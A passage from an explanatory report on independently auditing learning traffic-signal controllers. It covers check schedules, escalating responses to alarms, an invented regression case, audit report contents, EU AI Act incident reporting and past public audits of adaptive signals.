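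A city's auditor should therefore write a list of risks before reading the vendor's, then compare the two and ask who accepted each missing risk. The thresholds should come from the council's tolerances. The auditor should also recalculate the main metrics from the raw event logs with separate software. Suppose the vendor's program leaves out any hour with a camera fault and reports 10 waits of more than 80 seconds among 49,000 requests. If the 1,000 requests it left out contain another 40 such waits, the true rate is about five times the reported one.

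Recalculating the metrics doesn't help if the raw logs are wrong, so the auditor also needs independent video and proof of which version is running. As a last check, the auditor can insert a known fault, such as a test record with a four-minute wait, and see whether the reported status changes. Repeating all the vendor's work every week would cost too much, so the auditor can recalculate the main metrics weekly, check samples monthly and review the list of risks once a year.

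### A calendar of checks

Fraunhofer FOKUS puts the usual interval between audits at six to twelve months, during which the illustrative network would adopt 26 to 52 policies. Reviews of ordinary signals can be much less frequent. AITPM's *Network Optimisation* describes Melbourne's signal programme, which aims to review each metropolitan site every four years.

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance in periodic deep assessments, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. The following calendar applies this to the illustrative network.

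| When | Checks | Who does them |
|---|---|---|
| Every cycle | Crossing times, conflicting greens, the 90-second limit | Cabinet hardware and the city's logger |
| Every day | Missing records, hashes, clocks, camera faults, longest waits at each intersection | Operator |
| Every learning step | The 500 scenarios, the shadow run, comparison with the approved baseline | Vendor, with the auditor recalculating the results |
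| Every month | Video and cabinet settings at four random intersections, near misses by group, new secret scenarios | Auditor |
| Every year | Full reassessment, crash records, staff interviews, fallback drill | Assessor and auditor |
| After an incident or vendor release | Snapshot and logs secured, replay, search for the cause, check of the certificate's conditions | Operator at once, then the auditor |

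The monthly sample can't replace the daily check of all 40 intersections. If a fault affects six of them, a random sample of four has only a 49 per cent chance of including any of the six. With a fresh draw each month, any given intersection has a 28 per cent chance of going a year without being filmed.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For example, a finding that policy 31 is safe should lapse when policy 32 goes into service, unless the auditor has assessed the envelope that covers both. A city whose adaptive signals don't relearn runs the check in the weekly row after each release or change of settings instead.

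### Responses in order of severity

The city should decide in advance who may order each response to an alarm and how quickly it must happen, because an alarm alone doesn't show the operator what to do. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Response | Who may order it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | Auditor or operator | The same day, for at most two weeks |
| Freezing the learning | Auditor or operator, each alone | One hour, and always before the next policy is installed |
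| Narrowing the change envelope | The assessor who approved it | One week |
| Returning to an earlier version | Operator, after hearing the auditor | Two days, including a test |
| Switching to the fallback plan | Any duty engineer, alone | Five minutes |
| Suspending the certificate | The body that issued it | One day provisionally, ten working days for a full decision |

Closer monitoring means adding cameras, daily counts or staff at the kerb. People may remain at risk while everyone waits for more data, so the order needs an end date and a result that would trigger the next step.

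Freezing stops the policy from getting worse through further learning. It suits most statistical alarms, some of which will be false, because it is easy to do and undo. But it leaves the version that caused the alarm in service, and that version can't adapt if a road closes the following week.

A narrower envelope might limit changes to 1 second a week and 3 seconds from the baseline, instead of 3 and 6. This can prolong a fault. If the current policy is 5 seconds from the baseline, it would need two weeks to get back inside the new envelope at 1 second a week. The assessor should therefore move the system to an acceptable version before tightening the limits.

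An earlier version restored to fix a regression may not be tuned for current traffic. A signal policy from before a school opened may give its pupils too little time to cross, and one trained with older camera software may respond wrongly to the new software's counts. An old release can also bring back faults that the vendor has since corrected. The operator should keep several earlier versions ready and simulate each one monthly with current traffic.

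The fallback plan removes the learned policy altogether, but this lengthens queues, which may delay ambulances. Even established adaptive signals can work less well when central control is lost. ITS International's *New South Wales traffic management systems vulnerable, audit finds* reports the state auditor's warning that a disaster at the main data centre would probably increase congestion, because controllers would have to work region by region.

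Suspending the certificate doesn't change how the traffic lights operate. If nobody has decided which version may run in the meantime, the city may keep using the suspended one because it has no approved alternative. A computer could revoke ETSI's living certificate within seconds, but a false alarm that automatically switched control at 40 intersections during rush hour could itself cause crashes. Automatic revocation should therefore alert a duty engineer, who decides how to run the signals.

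The city doesn't have to go through these responses in order. If a crossing time is too short, the city should switch to the fallback plan at once. It should not need the vendor's consent for any of the responses, but both the operator and the auditor should have to agree before normal operation resumes. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, an operator with reason to believe that a system presents a risk must also by law suspend its use and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority. That authority can order corrective action or have the system withdrawn.

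### A case from alarm to closure

This case, like the network, is invented. On Monday 30 November, policy 44 replaced policy 43 at all 40 intersections after passing its release test. By Wednesday morning, the daily report showed longer pedestrian waits at six intersections on one road. The city measures the wait that one pedestrian in 20 exceeds. At these six intersections, it was 68 seconds under the approved baseline, 70 under policy 43 and 81 under policy 44. The city tolerated an increase of up to 5 seconds over the baseline. Every registered request got a green within 90 seconds, but only because the fixed rule outside the policy supplied it 180 times in two days, compared with 20 times in the same two days a week earlier.

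Among 40 intersections, a few will exceed the tolerance by chance. If each had a 2 per cent chance of exceeding it in any week, six or more would do so in the same week about once every 7,000 weeks. That figure assumes the intersections are independent, but these six shared the same traffic, so the auditor treated it as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

At ten o'clock on Wednesday, the auditor ordered closer monitoring and the operator froze the system's learning. The auditor put cameras at all six intersections that afternoon, and the vendor delivered the snapshots on Thursday. The table shows how the auditor tested the possible explanations.

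| Explanation | What it would lead us to expect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | Different choices for the same inputs | In replay, policy 44 skipped 11 per cent of the pedestrian greens that policy 43 gave at the six intersections, and 0.3 per cent elsewhere |
| Diverted traffic | A rise from 2 November, when roadworks sent more cars down this road | Waits rose by 2 seconds in four weeks, then by 11 when policy 44 arrived |
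| Failing cameras | More people missed than before | The cameras missed 5 per cent of people in October and 5 per cent now |
| Bad weather | Longer waits across the city | No change at the other 34 intersections |
| Faulty records | Logged waits that differ from the video | Differences of less than one second |

The policy was the immediate cause, and it had changed because of the roadworks. The vendor had left the closed street out of the training data, as the envelope required, but kept the data from the diversion route. Four of the eight weeks of data from these six intersections therefore contained unusually heavy traffic, and the policy learned to favour cars there. It had passed the release test because the test averaged over the whole network, and a rise of 13 seconds at six of the 40 intersections raised that average by only 2 seconds.

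The operator chose policy 43 as the replacement over policy 40, the last version trained before the roadworks. In simulations of the current traffic, policy 40 reduced the longest waits to 69 seconds and policy 43 reduced them to 71. But the queue of diverted cars blocked the hospital entrance in 14 of 200 runs with policy 40, compared with 2 with policy 43 and 31 with the fallback plan. The operator installed policy 43 at all 40 intersections at once, at 3 a.m. on Friday, because nobody had tested a mixture of policies.

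The confirmed regression ended the approval of the change envelope, but the assessor allowed policy 43 to stay in service without relearning. Over the next two weeks, the longest waits at the six intersections returned to 70 seconds, and the share of people crossing on red fell from 9 to 6 per cent. About 2,000 people a day cross there, so policy 44 may have led to about 240 extra crossings on red in its four days. Nobody was injured. Running policy 44 again would have given stronger evidence, but the auditor already had good reason to think it was more dangerous.

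The vendor changed its data filter to exclude diversion routes, and the city added a wait limit for each intersection to the envelope. The auditor wrote 40 secret scenarios with diverted traffic. Policy 45 passed them, received the assessor's approval and went into service on 11 January. Four weeks later, waits at every intersection were within 2 seconds of the baseline. The auditor closed the case on 8 February and published the report on 1 March, after the 15 working days that the contract gives the vendor to point out errors.

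### What the report must state

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A report on a learning system also has to identify the system versions it covers and the conditions under which its conclusion no longer holds. The table lists each part and its content for the waiting-time case.

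| Part | Waiting-time case |
|---|---|
| System | Policies 43 to 45, with camera software, settings and dates of service |
| Question and limit | Whether the longest waits rose by more than the 5 seconds that the council allows |
| Evidence and access | Event logs, snapshots and the auditor's video. The auditor didn't request source code |
| Finding | A rise of 13 seconds over the baseline at six intersections, for four days |
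| Strength of the evidence | A comparison over time, supported by replay, without a randomised trial |
| Explanations considered | The five in the table above, with the evidence on each |
| Decisions | Each order, with its time, its reason and the person who gave it |
| Not tested | Waits of wheelchair users, crossings after midnight, effects on crashes, policy 45 in diverted traffic on the street |
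| Recommendations | A better data filter, a limit for each intersection, tests with diverted traffic |
| Validity | The finding on policy 45 lapses with a new version, a camera update or a new road layout |
| Replies | Comments from the vendor and the operator, and the auditor's answers |

Auditors can easily leave out the list of what they didn't test, because it makes their work look incomplete. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's (2022) follow-up on the city's traffic signals is a good model. In it, the office explains that it makes no finding on whether the transport department's new procedures work, because it didn't observe or test them. It adds that a finding would require a new audit with full testing.

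NTOC's *Traffic Signal Audit Guide* describes an American procedure in which auditors present draft recommendations to the system's owner, who prepares a formal response. The auditors may then revise their recommendations. Printing the response next to the findings lets readers see what changed and why.

### Reporting serious incidents

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to certain outcomes, including death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline ranges from two to 15 days, according to Jones Walker (2025). The provider normally has 15 days after learning of the incident, but ten if someone died and two if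 critical infrastructure was seriously and irreversibly disrupted.

The waiting-time case would not have qualified, because nobody was hurt. If a car had seriously injured someone who gave up waiting and crossed on red, the vendor would have had to report it once a link to the timings was reasonably likely. Such a link is hard to show for a single crash. A more dangerous policy might cause extra crashes every year without any one of them being clearly traceable to it, so incident reporting can't replace the search for regressions.

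The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the draft gives a deployer 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. Until the authorities have been informed, nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A network that relearns every week could break this rule automatically. The operator should therefore freeze the learning and take a snapshot immediately, notify the vendor and the authority, and then change the version. If people are in immediate danger, the operator should start the fallback plan first and rely on the snapshot to preserve the evidence.

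The draft also sets a lighter duty for sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules. Taylor Wessing's examples include critical infrastructure, which is subject to EU laws on cybersecurity (NIS2) and on the resilience of critical entities (CER). In those sectors, the AI Act would require reports only of fundamental rights infringements. A pedestrian injury caused by a slow green light is neither a cyberattack nor a network breakdown, so neither set of rules might require a report of it.

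It is also unclear when the reporting duty begins. Article 73 originally applied from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include city infrastructure. But according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates. A vendor can reply that a duty for high-risk systems means little until the rules defining them apply. The city can avoid this argument if its contract requires the 24-hour notice and a copy of every incident report. The contract's reporting threshold should be lower than the Act's, covering, for example, every confirmed regression and every failed switch to the fallback plan.

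### Published audits and known failures

Public auditors have examined adaptive signals for more than ten years, but mostly for congestion, planning, security or spending. In Melbourne, where signals run on SCATS, *Using ICT to Improve Traffic Management* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2014) found no strategy or coordinated plan for using the state's traffic systems in wider transport and land-use planning. Trams and buses also didn't always get the priority they needed because tracking equipment was obsolete.

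Ten years later, the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Effectiveness of Arterial Road Congestion Initiatives* (2024) examined a programme of signal retiming. The transport department had set no objectives or baselines for the programme as a whole. It compared travel times before and after each retiming without allowing for changes that would have happened anyway. The auditors built their own statistical model, which had limitations, and found no statistically significant improvement on most of the roads. In the department's own review of a sample of 20 roads, three accounted for 84 per cent of the travel time saved.

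This audit is the most useful precedent for a learning system, although its subject was congestion. The auditors reanalysed the data rather than accept the department's comparison, but they still couldn't determine whether the programme had worked because nobody had set a baseline at the start. An auditor looking for a safety regression would have the same problem.

Audits elsewhere have looked less directly at how the signals behave. In Chicago, the original audit found that without a signal management plan, the city could not ensure that its timings promoted safety, Smart Cities Dive reported. In New South Wales, the auditor-general found that risk management covered the control centre but not the whole SCATS network of about 4,000 signals, according to iTnews' *Auditor says hackers could cause trouble on NSW roads*. The California Department of Finance audited the spending on two adaptive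 signal projects in Los Angeles that had received $18 million in state funds.

As of October 2026, no independent audit of a learning controller in service appears to have been published. There may be little to audit, because no public account describes a controller that keeps training on live traffic. Cities may also have commissioned audits and kept them confidential.

There is also little public record of failures after updates. SCOOT's version history shows that stages could end too early or run too long until a 2016 release corrected the code. It doesn't list the junctions or the dates, or record whether anyone was hurt. If a city published a case like the one above, with the failed version, the cause and the remedy, other users of the same product could check their own streets.
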